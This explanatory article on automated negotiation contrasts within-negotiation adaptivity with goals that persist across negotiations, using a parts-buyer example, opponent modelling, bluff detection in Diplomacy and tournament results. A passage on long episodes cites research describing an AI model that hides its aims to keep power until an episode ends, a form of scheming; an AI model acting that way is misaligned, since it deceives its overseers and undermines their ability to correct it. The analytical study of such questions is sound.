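# Adapting within a negotiation versus goals that persist across negotiations in AI agents

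## What separates adapting within a negotiation from having goals that outlast it?

Automated negotiation is bargaining by software on behalf of a person or organisation. Researchers have worked on it since the 1980s, and some firms now let the software close deals without human approval. Walmart does this for replenishment terms on frequently purchased, low-margin items, according to the MIT Center for Transportation and Logistics' *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*. To negotiate well, software has to react to the other side during the talks. Whether it also needs goals that extend beyond them is a separate question, and it bears on a dispute about advanced AI. Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes on the future of AI, holds that many systems performing bounded tasks, which he calls "comprehensive AI services" (CAIS), can supply general AI capability. He contrasts these with an "AGI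 agent", a single self-modifying system of general ability that pursues open-ended goals in the world, which he thinks is not needed for that capability. Critics often argue that goal-directed agents would beat bounded services in competition, and bargaining is a clear case of competition.

### The parts buyer

Suppose a manufacturer needs 1,000 brackets a month and has an AI negotiate the purchase with a new supplier each month. Each month's bargaining, from the opening offer to agreement or breakdown, is one *episode*. The manufacturer is the *principal*, the person or organisation for whom the AI negotiates. It could make the brackets itself for $10 apiece, so $10 is its *reservation value*, the worst deal it will accept rather than walk away. *The current state of automated negotiation theory* (Vente, Kimmig and colleagues, 2020) defines reservation value in nearly the same way. The supplier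 has a reservation value too, say $6, and keeps it hidden. The *payoff* of an episode is the value of the outcome to the side the negotiator represents. If the two sides settle at $7.50, the manufacturer gains $2.50 a bracket, for a payoff of $2,500, and if talks break down, the payoff is zero.

The numbers are invented, but researchers test AI buyers in much the same way. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) put language models in charge of a simulated online merchant for a year and had them haggle with suppliers whose lowest prices they could not see. One supplier quotes ¥149.81 for an item that resells at ¥199.75, but would accept as little as ¥101.27. The buyer and supplier have ¥98.48 to divide, and a buyer that accepts the opening quote gets about half of it.

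*Within-episode adaptivity* means changing offers and tactics in response to what happens during the episode. If the bracket supplier drops from $9 to $8.20 in two rounds, an adaptive buyer may conclude that the price can go lower and hold its own offer at $7. An *opponent model* is the buyer's estimate of the supplier's preferences, limits or likely next moves. A *cross-episode goal* is an aim that would lead a negotiator to accept a worse result in this episode to gain in later ones. The buyer can interpret the supplier's concessions and respond to them without having such a goal.

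### Two objectives

Write *u*₀ for the payoff of the present episode, *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on for the payoffs of the episodes after it, and *h* for the history the negotiator has to go on: the offers made so far, plus anything it remembers from before. A negotiator whose interest stops at the end of the episode picks each move to maximise

E[ *u*₀ | *h* ],

the expected payoff of this episode given the history. A negotiator with a cross-episode goal maximises, in the simplest case,

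E[ *u*₀ + γ*u*₁ + γ²*u*₂ + … | *h* ].

The *discount factor* γ, a number from 0 up to 1, sets how much later payoffs count. At γ = 0.9, a gain of $1,000 next month counts as much as $900 now, and the same gain in two months counts as much as $810 now. At γ = 0, every later term vanishes and the second objective becomes the first. *Human irrationality* (2021) uses this limit to model short-sighted people, who act only for the immediate reward as γ falls towards zero.

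The terms after *u*₀ make up the *continuation value*, the expected payoff from all later episodes given how the present one ends. If today's outcome doesn't affect later payoffs, these terms add a constant, and the same move is best under both objectives. This is nearly true for a parts buyer that negotiates with a new supplier every month, in a trade where suppliers never talk to each other, so an observer could watch it for years without learning which objective it has.

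Episode-bound goals are easy to confuse with *myopic* training. *MONA* (2025) describes myopic training as counting only the reward of the next action, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) counts the discounted sum of current and future rewards. The episode-bound parts buyer plans ahead until the deal closes, so it is not myopic in this sense. For example, it may open at $6.50, fully expecting a refusal, because a low opening improves the price it reaches five rounds later.

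The other confusion comes from negotiation theory, which has its own discount factor. Vente and colleagues give the standard form, which multiplies a deal's value by δ^t, where *t* is the fraction of the available time used. With δ = 0.8, a $2,500 deal struck at the halfway point is worth about $2,236. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) applies the same idea to supply contracts and reports the share of the possible surplus that language-model agents realise, both before and after discounting for delay. This δ accounts only for delay within one negotiation. A buyer can be in a hurry to close today and still care a lot about next year, or the reverse.

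### The test

One question separates the two objectives: would the negotiator accept a worse result now for a gain in a later episode?

Suppose this month's supplier would settle at $7.50, but offers to recommend the buyer to next month's supplier if the buyer pays $8.00. The recommendation is certain to take 80 cents off next month's price, so the favour costs $500 today and saves $800 later. At γ = 0.9, the later saving is worth $720 to the buyer today, so it should accept. At γ = 0.5, the saving is worth only $400, so the buyer should refuse, even though it cares about later months and would have paid $300 for the same favour. At γ = 0, the buyer refuses however large the later saving is. A single refusal therefore doesn't show that the buyer ignores later months, and the test has to vary the size of the saving.

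Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, built about the smallest possible version of this problem. Their agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting raises its current reward by 1/2 and lowers its next reward by 1. An agent that always defects gets −1/2 per step, and one that always cooperates gets 0, so cooperation is the better choice for any agent with a discount factor γ above 1/2. Krueger and colleagues set γ to 0 and counted cooperation as a failure, since it meant that a learner they intended to be short-sighted was giving up immediate reward for later reward. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) uses a longer delay. At any step the agent can take a small reward or wait *N* steps for one more than *N* times as large.

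Behaviour on such tests can wrongly suggest that an agent has a cross-episode goal or that it lacks one. Krueger and colleagues point out that a learner may fail to pursue an incentive because of limited capacity, too little training or chance. A parts buyer that turns down the introduction may not have understood it, and a clumsy buyer might pay $8.00 for no reason. A concession is evidence of a cross-episode goal only if the buyer stops making it when the later gain is removed.

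The manufacturer could also instruct its AI to credit an introduction with $800 in this month's score. The AI would then take the deal even though it had no goals beyond that month. Only the manufacturer would have an interest in later months.

### Information, skill, reputation and goals

Information, trained skill, reputation and goals can all persist from one episode to the next, and discussions of "long-term" negotiators tend to conflate them. The first three can persist even if no goal does. *Carried-over information* means the data and skill from earlier episodes that a negotiator uses in the present one, whatever its goals.

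Keeping data from one negotiation to the next does not by itself give an agent a goal that outlasts them. The parts buyer keeps a file on what suppliers in the trade have accepted and consults it every month to get the lowest price that month, but would not pay a cent more today to get a better price in November. *Automated Configuration and Usage of Strategy Portfolios for Bargaining* (Renting, Hoos and Jonker, 2022) describes a similar negotiator, which records how each opponent bargains and uses the record to choose among three strategies when it meets that opponent again over a different problem. In a tournament, it earned an average payoff of 0.788 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.742 for the best single strategy, a gain of 6.2%. The tuning scored each negotiation on its own payoff, so it never rewarded accepting less now to gain more later. Even when the agent meets a new opponent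 and needs two encounters to gather data, it plays its best all-round strategy in both.

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) gives a formal model of an agent that faces a sequence of decisions and learns from the rewards of past ones. The agent aims for the highest reward on its present decision and ignores the consequences for future decisions, even though its choices can affect which decisions it faces later.

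An agent can keep its negotiating skill without keeping data on anyone. If the manufacturer wipes the file every month but keeps the same trained model, the buyer can still haggle. *Towards General Negotiation Strategies with End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trained a policy that could handle negotiation problems of different sizes, but the policy's design probably limited its ability to learn about a particular opponent. Its results fell sharply when its opponents included agents from a 2022 negotiation competition.

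*Reputation* is what later counterparts believe about a negotiator, or about the name it acts under, based on its past conduct. If the manufacturer switched to a new AI with no file and no interest in the future, suppliers who had heard that the firm pays late would still ask for cash up front. In an experiment in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), language-model agents rate one another after each game and consider the ratings when making decisions in the next. An agent's reputation there depends on its counterparts' ratings, whatever the agent itself remembers or wants.

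An agent's goal can persist across negotiations even when nothing else does. For example, a parts buyer might start every month with an empty file, get no further training and trade under a new name, but always have the instruction to minimise the manufacturer's spending over the year. It would pay the extra $500 for the introduction, and next month it would get a good price without any record of why.

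Measured behaviour shows something like this separation. Fan and colleagues told their models to finish the year with as much money as possible and gave them a store for notes that lasted all year. Learning each supplier's floor price would have saved them money. Yet across 8,647 repeat purchases of the same item from the same honest supplier, 16 of the 18 models showed no clear sign of pushing the price down. The benchmark compares each repeat price with the best price the model had already won, and scores 1.0 if the order of a model's prices looks random. The median model scored 1.369, which is worse than random. The two exceptions were Qwen3.8-Max-Preview at 0.834 and Gemini 3.5 Flash at 0.918. Each model had only five runs, and Qwen3.8-Max-Preview comes from the same Alibaba group that built the benchmark.

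Fan and colleagues offer three possible causes and cannot tell them apart: old price records dropped out of the models' working context, the models hardly used the note store, and no training took place during the year. An instruction to maximise year-end wealth also does not prove that a model adopted that goal. Still, the models clearly differed from Renting and colleagues' agent, since they were given a year-long objective but mostly failed to carry information over, whereas that agent had carried-over information but no reason to look past the current deal.

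### Four kinds of negotiator

Adaptivity is about how a negotiator responds to its counterpart, while a cross-episode goal is about what it is trying to achieve. A negotiator can have either without the other.

| | No cross-episode goal | Cross-episode goal |
|---|---|---|
| **Not adaptive** | Opens at $6.50 and adds 25 cents a round up to $9, whatever the supplier does | Offers every supplier $8.00, take it or leave it, and loses some deals so that later suppliers stop haggling |
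| **Adaptive** | Reads the supplier's concessions and takes the best price available this month | Reads the supplier's concessions, but pays above the best price when this buys a larger saving later |

A rigid buyer with a lasting goal may look odd, and people forget this combination more often than the others. When a supplier's costs are $8.30, this buyer forgoes up to $1,700 of payoff, because one exception would show other suppliers that its price is negotiable. It pursues its goal by refusing to adapt. The agent in Krueger and colleagues' test is even more rigid. It observes nothing, and its whole policy is one number, the probability of defecting. When that number is near zero, the agent gives up 1/2 now for 1 later at almost every step.

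The suppliers in *E-Commerce Bench* are the opposite case, since they adapt within each deal but have no goal that extends to the next. A fixed program sets their prices and adjusts to the buyer's pace, bargaining more firmly if the buyer concedes quickly. Each new round of bargaining over an item starts a fresh copy of the program with the same hidden price floor.

*Pilot* (2020) describes an adaptive negotiator that also works across deals. The agent won that year's Human-Agent Negotiation Challenge, which ran over three negotiations. It waits until its human partner has revealed some preferences and then asks for a favour. If the partner agrees, the agent makes an offer that greatly benefits itself. When it later returns the favour, it concedes three items beyond a reasonable opening offer. The example is debatable because the designers wrote the exchange of favours into the agent, so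 the interest in the whole series may have been theirs rather than the agent's.

### Long episodes

An AI can plan across a long episode without having a cross-episode goal. The manufacturer might spend eight months and fifty meetings negotiating a single supply contract. An AI handling those talks would need patience, memory and elaborate plans, but it could still have no goals for what happens after the contract is signed.

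The boundary depends partly on who draws it. Fan and colleagues use "episode" for the entire simulated year and "session" for one bargain with a supplier. A model that overpays in March to get a better price in June has a cross-episode goal as defined here, because it accepts a loss in one negotiation to gain in another. But both negotiations fall within the single year over which the benchmark scores the model.

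The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) separates two senses of "episode" in AI training. The "intuitive" episode is whatever natural unit the developers choose, such as a game of chess or a chat with a user. The "incentivized" episode is the span over which training actively punishes a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. If training runs from January to July, that span cannot exceed six months, and it may be much shorter. Neither kind of episode determines what the model ends up wanting. A model trained to collect gold coins within ten minutes could, in principle, learn to want as many coins as possible over all time, since that goal might score just as well in those ten minutes. *Scheming AIs* also notes that a model that cares only about what happens within the episode may still hide its aims to keep its power until the episode ends, and that over a long episode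 this can closely resemble long-horizon scheming.

A cross-episode goal can also have an end point. *Human irrationality* includes a model of a person who values all rewards equally up to a fixed horizon and ignores any beyond it. A parts buyer like this with a horizon of twelve monthly orders would pay for an introduction in March but refuse the same offer in December.

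## How does a negotiator adapt within one negotiation?

In some negotiations, a negotiator has no need to adapt. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, analysed two players who must divide a pie of size 1. They take turns proposing a split, and the other player either accepts or refuses and makes the next proposal. Each refusal delays agreement by a round, and a share received one round later is worth only δ₁ times as much to player 1 and δ₂ times as much to player 2. These factors measure impatience within a single negotiation and are separate from γ, the weight on later episodes. Both players know both factors, and each knows that the other will play as well as possible.

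Let *x* be the share player 1 gets when it proposes, and *y* the share player 2 gets when it proposes. By refusing, player 2 can get *y* a round later, which is worth δ₂*y* to it now. Player 1 therefore offers exactly δ₂*y* and keeps *x* = 1 − δ₂*y*. By the same reasoning, *y* = 1 − δ₁*x*. Putting the second equation into the first gives

*x* = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂).

With δ₁ = 0.9 and δ₂ = 0.8, player 1 gets 0.2/0.28, or about 0.71 of the pie. Player 2 accepts the first offer, so the talks end before either side has seen anything to react to. If player 2 had opened instead, player 1 would have got about 0.64. Rubinstein also covers players who pay a fixed cost per round. In that case, a first mover with the lower cost takes the whole pie.

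The parts buyer doesn't know the supplier's costs, how much the supplier cares about delivery dates, or when the supplier has to close the deal. Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues (2015) note in *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation* that agents in game-theoretic models usually don't model their opponents, because the assumption of perfect rationality lets them work out a strategy in advance. When preferences are private, each offer is evidence about them, and a negotiator that uses this evidence can do better than one with a fixed plan.

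People also depart from the theory when their preferences are known. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (Kraus, 2016) describes an agent that played one side of a simulated fishing dispute between Canada and Spain. It had full information about the stakes, but not about how people would respond to it, and it followed its equilibrium strategy exactly. The agreements it would propose or accept never changed, so the people facing it grew frustrated, and the talks often ended without a deal. Its designers then let it accept somewhat less than the equilibrium payoff and changed its opening offer to leave room for concessions. They also made it raise its estimate of the chance that the other side would walk out each time it received a threatening message.

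### Working out what the other side wants

A negotiator can build an opponent model *offline*, from records of earlier negotiations, or *online*, from what happens in the present one. Online modeling is part of within-episode adaptivity, and it has to work from limited data before a deadline. Software has an advantage over people because it can see more offers in the time available. Baarslag and colleagues point out that people may exchange only about ten offers in a negotiation, while programs can exchange thousands in under a minute.

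The most common probabilistic method is Bayesian updating. The negotiator lists the types of counterpart it might be facing, gives each a starting probability (the *prior*), and revises these after every offer:

P(type | offer) = P(offer | type) × P(type) / P(offer).

The difficult part is P(offer | type), the chance that a given type would have made this offer. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard solution, which assumes that the counterpart starts out demanding and gradually lowers its target. A given type is then likely to make an offer if the offer's value to that type is about equal to the target at that moment.

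Suppose the parts buyer is negotiating over price and delivery date. It assumes the supplier is either price-minded, with price making up 80% of a deal's value and delivery 20%, or schedule-minded, with the weights reversed. The supplier holds its price, which it scores at 1.0, but agrees to a rushed delivery, which it scores at only 0.2. A price-minded supplier would value this offer at 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84, and a schedule-minded one at 0.36. If the buyer expects the supplier to aim for a value of 0.8 at this stage, the offer fits the first type far better. Konishi and colleagues use a bell curve to convert the distance from the target into a likelihood. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the offer is about 11 times as likely to come from a price-minded supplier, which raises the buyer's estimate that the supplier is price-minded from 50% to 92%. The buyer can then press for fast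 delivery, which a price-minded supplier gives up more readily than price.

Konishi and colleagues also use what the counterpart says. A language model turns each remark into a structured signal, such as a preference for one issue, and the method assumes that the probability of a counterpart stating that preference equals the weight the counterpart gives the issue. A price-minded supplier would then say "Price matters most to us" with probability 0.8 and a schedule-minded one with probability 0.2, so hearing it raises the buyer's confidence that the supplier is price-minded from 92% to 98%. In a simulated six-party negotiation over a sports facility, using remarks as well as offers cut the average squared error in one party's estimates of the other five from 189 to 159, though its estimate for the mayor got worse.

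This method assumes that the supplier is telling the truth. If the price-minded supplier claimed that delivery mattered most, the buyer's confidence would fall from 92% to 73%, and the buyer might start making concessions on delivery, which the supplier hardly values. Konishi and colleagues leave bluffing to future work and suggest weighting remarks by how well they match the speaker's offers.

Bayesian updating also takes much more computation as the number of issues grows. Five issues can be ranked in 120 ways and ten in about 3.6 million, without counting the possible values of each option within an issue. Many competition agents therefore use a *frequency model*, which counts how often the opponent changes its position on each issue. If "payment within 30 days" appears in all of a supplier's twenty offers while the delivery date has changed nine times, the model gives payment terms a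 high weight and delivery a low one. Similarly, if the buyer sends back the supplier's own proposal with one term changed and the supplier refuses, the buyer has learned that this term matters to the supplier.

Counting offers takes little computation, but it works only if the offers reflect the other side's preferences, which that side can obscure. *ChargingBoul* (Shymanski, 2025) describes a competition agent that picks its offers at random from among those with similar payoffs, partly to make its strategy harder to detect.

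An even simpler model sorts the counterpart into one of a few known types. Kraus describes QOAgent, which updates its estimate of a person's type after every action. One type has a long-term orientation towards the final agreement, and another has a more limited one. QOAgent can therefore account for a counterpart's concern for the future even though it negotiates with each person only once.

### Estimating limits and deadlines

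When price is the only issue, knowing a counterpart's reservation value is enough to tell which offers it could accept. Baarslag and colleagues trace the oldest and most popular way of estimating this value to Zeng and Sycara. The negotiator lists possible limits, uses knowledge of the trade to give each a starting probability, and updates the probabilities by assuming that early offers are far from the limit. If the parts buyer ends up with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for limits of $6, $7 and $8, its estimate is the weighted average, $6.70.

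Other methods fit a curve to the concessions. A common family of strategies makes the offer depend only on time. For a supplier that opens at price *p*₀ and has a limit *L*, the simplest version is

*p*(*t*) = *p*₀ − (*p*₀ − *L*) × *t*^(1/*e*),

where *t* runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the supplier's deadline, and *e* sets the pace. Negotiation researchers call a strategy with *e* below 1 "Boulware": it holds firm and concedes at the end. One with a higher *e* is a "Conceder", which gives way early.

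A buyer can learn little about a supplier's limit from a single offer. Suppose two suppliers open at $9. At the halfway point, a Boulware supplier with *e* = 0.2 and a limit of $6 asks about $8.91, and so does a Conceder with *e* = 2 and a limit of $8.87. The buyer could save almost $3 a bracket against the first and very little against the second, but can't tell them apart from these offers alone. A buyer that keeps fitting the curve can distinguish them by *t* = 0.8, when the Boulware supplier asks $8.02 and the Conceder asks $8.88.

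The deadline complicates this because *t* measures the supplier's time, not the buyer's. A supplier may concede slowly because its limit is high or because its deadline is far away. Some methods estimate the limit and the deadline together, and others assume a formula in which one determines the other. With a good estimate of the deadline, a buyer that can wait longer than the supplier can stall until the supplier starts making large concessions. Baarslag and colleagues caution that these methods make strong assumptions about the counterpart's strategy and apply to negotiations over a single issue. When they wrote, extending the methods to several issues was an open problem.

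### When to accept and when to change tactics

A negotiator that keeps learning must also decide when to accept an offer. The usual default is to accept if the offer is worth more than the counter-offer the negotiator is about to send. *MCTS-based Automated Negotiation Agent* (2019) calls such rules "myopic" if they consider only the opponent's last offer, a narrower sense than the one used for training. Other rules use the opponent's past concessions to predict whether better offers will arrive as the deadline approaches.

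*Optimal stopping* compares the current offer with the expected value of continuing the talks. Suppose the supplier offers $7.50, which gains the parts buyer $2.50 a bracket. The buyer thinks that if it holds out, it has a 60% chance of getting $7.00 and a 40% chance that the supplier walks away. Holding out is worth 0.6 × $3.00 = $1.80, so it should accept. Refusing would make sense only if the buyer thought the chance of getting $7.00 was above 83%. An opponent model helps by making the buyer's estimate of that chance more accurate.

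Some tactics adapt without any model of the other side. *Tit for tat* copies the other side's concessions. If the supplier drops its price from $9 to $8.20, the buyer raises its offer by a similar proportion, from $6.50 to about $7.10. This protects the buyer from conceding alone, but it doesn't account for what the supplier would accept.

A more capable negotiator uses its model of the counterpart to choose among tactics. One method in Baarslag and colleagues' survey fits several formulas to the counterpart's offers to learn whether its concessions depend on time, the other side's behaviour or some resource. If the supplier lowers its price as time passes, the buyer can hold firm and wait. If the supplier is playing tit for tat, holding firm stalls the talks, and the buyer has to concede something to get a concession in return.

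Shymanski's agent, ChargingBoul, which came second for individual payoff in a 2022 competition, makes such a classification with a simple method. It splits the list of offers it has received in half and counts the different offers in each half. If the later half has more, it adds one to an index and repeats the process on that half. A high index means that the opponent began making new offers only near the end. If the index is 5 or higher, the agent classifies the opponent as Boulware. Otherwise, it uses a similar index of how good the offers were to separate Hardliners, who barely concede, from Conceders.

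The agent then matches a Boulware opponent's stubbornness by setting its own exponent to *E* = 0.2 × 2^(5 − index). An index of 5 gives 0.2, and an index of 7 gives 0.05, which delays its concessions much longer. In the last moments, which are the final 3% of the time for an index of 5, it lowers its minimum target from 0.5 to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. It doesn't make this late concession to a Hardliner, on the reasoning that failed deals hurt a Hardliner more over a tournament.

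ChargingBoul computes both indices at the end of a negotiation and uses them to choose its strategy at the start of the next one with the same opponent. Shymanski lists switching strategies within a session as future work. Within a session, the agent updates a frequency model of the opponent's preferences and compares each incoming offer with the one it would make next. It refuses to make late concessions to Hardliners because its designer was thinking about the whole tournament.

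Switching during the talks is harder because the counterpart may be adapting too. A supplier that notices the buyer stalling may stall in turn, and the curve the buyer fitted to the first ten offers then no longer describes the eleventh. Baarslag and colleagues call this a moving-target problem. However, Vente and colleagues observe that a specialised agent that cannot adapt can be exploited by anyone who knows its strategy.

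### The bluffing buyer

A small example shows how much a negotiator can gain by listening to a counterpart that may lie. The AI now represents a seller whose cost is 50. The buyer's limit is equally likely to be 100 or 70. The seller names one final price, and the buyer accepts any price up to its limit.

If the seller learns nothing, it has two sensible choices. Asking 70 always succeeds and earns 20. Asking 100 earns 50 half the time, for an expected payoff of 25, so the seller should ask 100.

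Before the seller names its price, the buyer may say, "I can pay no more than 70." A buyer with the low limit says this with probability 0.9. A buyer with the high limit says it with probability 0.4, and is then bluffing. That makes four possible cases:

| Buyer's limit | What the buyer does | Probability | Payoff from asking 100 | Payoff from asking 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | Makes the claim | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0 | 20 |
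| 70 | Says nothing | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0 | 20 |
| 100 | Makes the claim | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | 50 | 20 |
| 100 | Says nothing | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 | 50 | 20 |

The seller hears the claim with probability 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.65. Given the claim, the limit is 70 with probability 0.45/0.65, or about 69%. Asking 100 would now earn 0.31 × 50, or about 15, on average, so the seller asks 70 and earns 20.

The buyer says nothing with probability 0.35. In that case, the chance that its limit is 100 is 0.30/0.35, or about 86%, and asking 100 earns about 43 on average. The expected payoff across both cases is 0.65 × 20 + 0.35 × 42.86 = 13 + 15 = 28. This is 3 more than the seller would expect without updating on the buyer's claim, even though that claim is often false.

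Detecting every bluff would add more. The seller would ask bluffing buyers for 100 instead of 70 and earn an extra 30 in 20% of negotiations, which would raise its expected payoff to 34. To reach 35, it would have to know every buyer's limit. The last 1 comes from low-limit buyers who say nothing. The seller loses them by asking for 100, and bluff detection doesn't help because they haven't bluffed.

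High-limit buyers have a good reason to bluff more often, because each successful bluff saves them 30. If they bluff with probability *b*, the seller's expected payoff from updating is 34 − 15*b* until *b* reaches 0.6, where it falls to 25, the payoff without updating. Beyond that point the claim is too unreliable to act on. If high-limit buyers always bluff, the seller still asks 100 when it hears the claim and earns 0.50 × 50 = 25. But now only low-limit buyers stay silent, so the seller can safely ask 70 in that 5% of cases and earn another 0.05 × 20 = 1. The total is 26, just 1 more than without updating. Perfect detection would still earn the seller 35, so detecting bluffs generally helps the seller more when buyers bluff more often.

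The seller might instead look for the buyer's limit by asking 100, then dropping to 70 after a refusal. This works only if the buyer doesn't expect the drop. Suppose a one-round delay reduces the value of a deal to 80% for both sides. A high-limit buyer that expects a price of 70 next round can get 0.8 × 30 = 24 by waiting, so it refuses anything above 76 now. A seller that opens at 76 and then drops to 70 expects to earn 0.5 × 26 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 20 = 21, less than the 25 it would expect from a firm price of 100.

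None of these calculations uses a payoff from a later episode. The inputs are the seller's cost, the buyer's two possible limits and their prior probabilities, how often each type of buyer makes the claim, what the buyer said, and, in the last variant, the cost of delay within the talks. The seller might have taken the claim rates from a file on past buyers, but using information from earlier deals doesn't give it an interest in later ones.

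### Detecting bluffs in Diplomacy

Unlike the seller in the example, real negotiators rarely know how often each type lies, so they have to look for other signs of lying. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies these signs in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players make private, non-binding agreements and then reveal their moves simultaneously. The method checks whether an offer is too good to be true by estimating what each side stands to gain or lose if the recipient goes along with it.

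Wongkamjan and colleagues first convert a message into the move it asks the recipient to make, *r*′, and the move the sender promises, *s*′. They compare these with the moves that the two players might otherwise make, *r* and *s*. The comparisons rely on CICERO, a program from Meta that plays Diplomacy at human level and can estimate each player's future rewards from any combination of moves. With *R* for the recipient's estimated reward and *S* for the sender's, the three measures are:

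- Bait = *R*(*r*′, *s*′) − *R*(*r*, *s*′), the recipient's gain from going along if the sender keeps its promise.
- Switch = *R*(*r*′, *s*′) − *R*(*r*′, *s*), the recipient's loss if it goes along and the sender breaks its promise.
- Edge = *S*(*r*′, *s*) − *S*(*r*, *s*), the sender's gain if the recipient goes along instead of making its own move *r*, with the sender playing *s* in both cases.

A small neural network takes these numbers along with a representation of the message's wording, and classifies the message as honest or deceptive.

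The test used 1,000 messages, including 80 lies, from games in which human players had marked their own lies. The detector caught 19 of the lies and wrongly flagged one honest message, for a precision of 0.95 (the share of flagged messages that were lies) and a recall of 0.238 (the share of lies flagged). That precision is high but based on only 20 flagged messages. Precision fell to 0.727 on a larger set of games between people and CICERO, where reviewers compared promises with the moves players then made.

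The language model Llama 3.1 8B had the opposite problem. When Wongkamjan and colleagues gave it the message, the board position and CICERO's prediction of the sender's moves, it caught 55% of the lies but also flagged 412 honest messages as lies. It often treated any difference from the predicted moves as deceit, although Diplomacy players usually have many reasonable moves. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, so the result is poor evidence about what current language models can do.

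The seller's problem shows why false alarms matter. If the seller's detector had the error rates of Wongkamjan and colleagues' method, its expected payoff would rise from 28 to about 29.4, compared with 34 for perfect detection. With the language model's error rates, a seller that asked 100 after every alarm would earn about 27.3, less than with no detector, because it would catch more than half the bluffs but also drive away nearly half the truthful buyers.

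These figures use the error rates of the Diplomacy method, but the method itself could not judge the buyer's claim as it stands, because "I can pay no more than 70" promises no action whose consequences a program could compare. The detector missed 61 lies, 41 of them because they too contained no proposed move that it could extract. When the researchers corrected the extracted moves by hand for the other 20, recall rose only to 0.300.

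CICERO's estimates also cover what happens after the current exchange of messages, since a betrayal this turn affects the rest of the game. The episode here is the whole game, so a player who keeps a promise because it will need an ally in five turns is still planning within one episode.

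## How much has adaptation added to the payoffs of programmed negotiators?

Researchers can measure how much an opponent model adds to a negotiator's payoff by running the same negotiator with and without one. Tournament results are easier to get but harder to interpret, because competing agents usually differ in more than their opponent models. Early tournaments raised doubts about whether such models help at all. In the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), a yearly contest between negotiation programs, the top three agents of 2010 and the top three of 2011 had no opponent model and beat agents that had one.

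### The same negotiator with and without a model

Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues, in *Measuring the Performance of Online Opponent Models in Automated Bilateral Negotiation*, took six opponent models from agents built for the competition and put each into the same simple negotiator. This negotiator lowers its target payoff over time, whatever the other side does. At each turn, it finds the offers worth about as much to it as the target and uses the model to pick the best one for the opponent. Suppose the parts buyer is equally willing to pay $7.50 for delivery within a week or $7.20 for delivery within three weeks. If its model indicates that the supplier cares mostly about its production schedule, it proposes the slower delivery. Without a model, it has no reason to prefer either offer.

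Each model ran in four versions of the negotiator, from stubborn to quick to concede, against eight opponents and on seven bargaining problems. The smallest problem had 27 possible deals and the largest had 188,160. Baarslag and colleagues also ran the negotiator with no model and with a perfect one, which knew the opponent's preferences exactly. The experiment took 17,920 negotiations in all. In some of them, the two sides had three minutes of real time. In the others, the clock stopped while an agent was thinking, so a slow model cost nothing. The average payoffs, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

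| Opponent model | Three-minute limit | Free thinking time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7125 | 0.7050 |
| Worst of the six | 0.7077 | 0.7111 |
| Best of the six | 0.7260 | 0.7199 |
| Perfect | 0.7285 | 0.7235 |

Under the time limit, the best model raised the average payoff by 0.0135 (1.9%), and the perfect model raised it by 0.0160 (2.2%). The best model therefore captured about 84% of the possible gain, so better learning of preferences could have added very little in this test.

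A negotiator with a bad opponent model can do worse than one with no model. The lowest-scoring model in the timed negotiations used Bayesian updating and assumed that the opponent conceded a constant amount each round, which many opponents don't do. One frequency model came first when thinking time didn't count but gained only 0.0031 under the time limit. It was so slow that the two sides averaged about 4,700 rounds, compared with about 7,400 when the negotiator had no model.

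The best model made 84% of its total gain against two of the eight opponents, adding 0.0515 against Gahboninho and 0.0388 against IAMcrazyHaggler. Against the other six, it added only 0.003 on average. Gahboninho and IAMcrazyHaggler both bargain hard. Baarslag and colleagues reason that a tough opponent will accept few of the offers a negotiator is willing to make, so a negotiator without an opponent model easily misses them and has to concede further. The best model added nothing against HardHeaded, a third tough agent. HardHeaded has a good opponent model of its own and already steers the talks towards deals that suit both sides, which leaves less room for the other side's model to improve the result.

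The gain also depended on the size of the problem. On the three smallest problems, with at most 384 possible deals, even perfect knowledge added only about 0.001. On the largest, it added 0.041. A deal is efficient if neither side could do better without the other doing worse. When there are many possible deals, a smaller share of them are efficient, so a negotiator that picks blindly is more likely to waste value.

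These figures measure only the gain from using an opponent model to choose among offers of about equal value to the negotiator. The negotiator never used the model to decide how much to demand, when to concede or whether to believe a claim. A buyer that haggles over price alone would gain nothing this way, since no two prices are equally good for it. The seller in the bluffing example raised its expected payoff from 25 to 28, or 12%, by changing its price based on what it learned. That example is invented and has only two types of buyer, but it shows that adaptation in general can add more than the 2.2% from the perfect model, which is the most this method can add.

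### When the other side states its limits

A counterpart can state what it won't accept, so the negotiator doesn't have to guess. Vente, Kimmig and colleagues (2020), in *Increasing negotiation performance at the edge of the network*, tested this with 1,044,900 simulated negotiations. Their protocol lets each side attach a constraint to its offer, naming one option on one issue that it will always refuse. For example, a parts supplier might add that it can't deliver within a week, and the buyer would then stop proposing that.

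Vente and colleagues generated 261,225 combinations of preferences and reservation values for the two sides. They ran each combination four times, once with and once without constraints for each of two strategies. One strategy picks offers at random from those the agent finds acceptable. The other starts with the agent's favourite deal and moves on to less preferred ones.

Random bidders got higher payoffs with constraints in 31% of the combinations, lower payoffs in 30% and the same in the rest. Agents that worked down the list got higher payoffs with constraints in 15%, lower payoffs in 3% and the same in 82%.

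Information about the counterpart is worth little to a negotiator whose strategy can't use it. Random bidders accept the first offer that clears their limit. A constraint can change which acceptable offer comes up first, but these bidders can't use it to get a better one. An agent with an ordered list can skip deals the other side has ruled out and is more likely to reach an acceptable one before time runs out.

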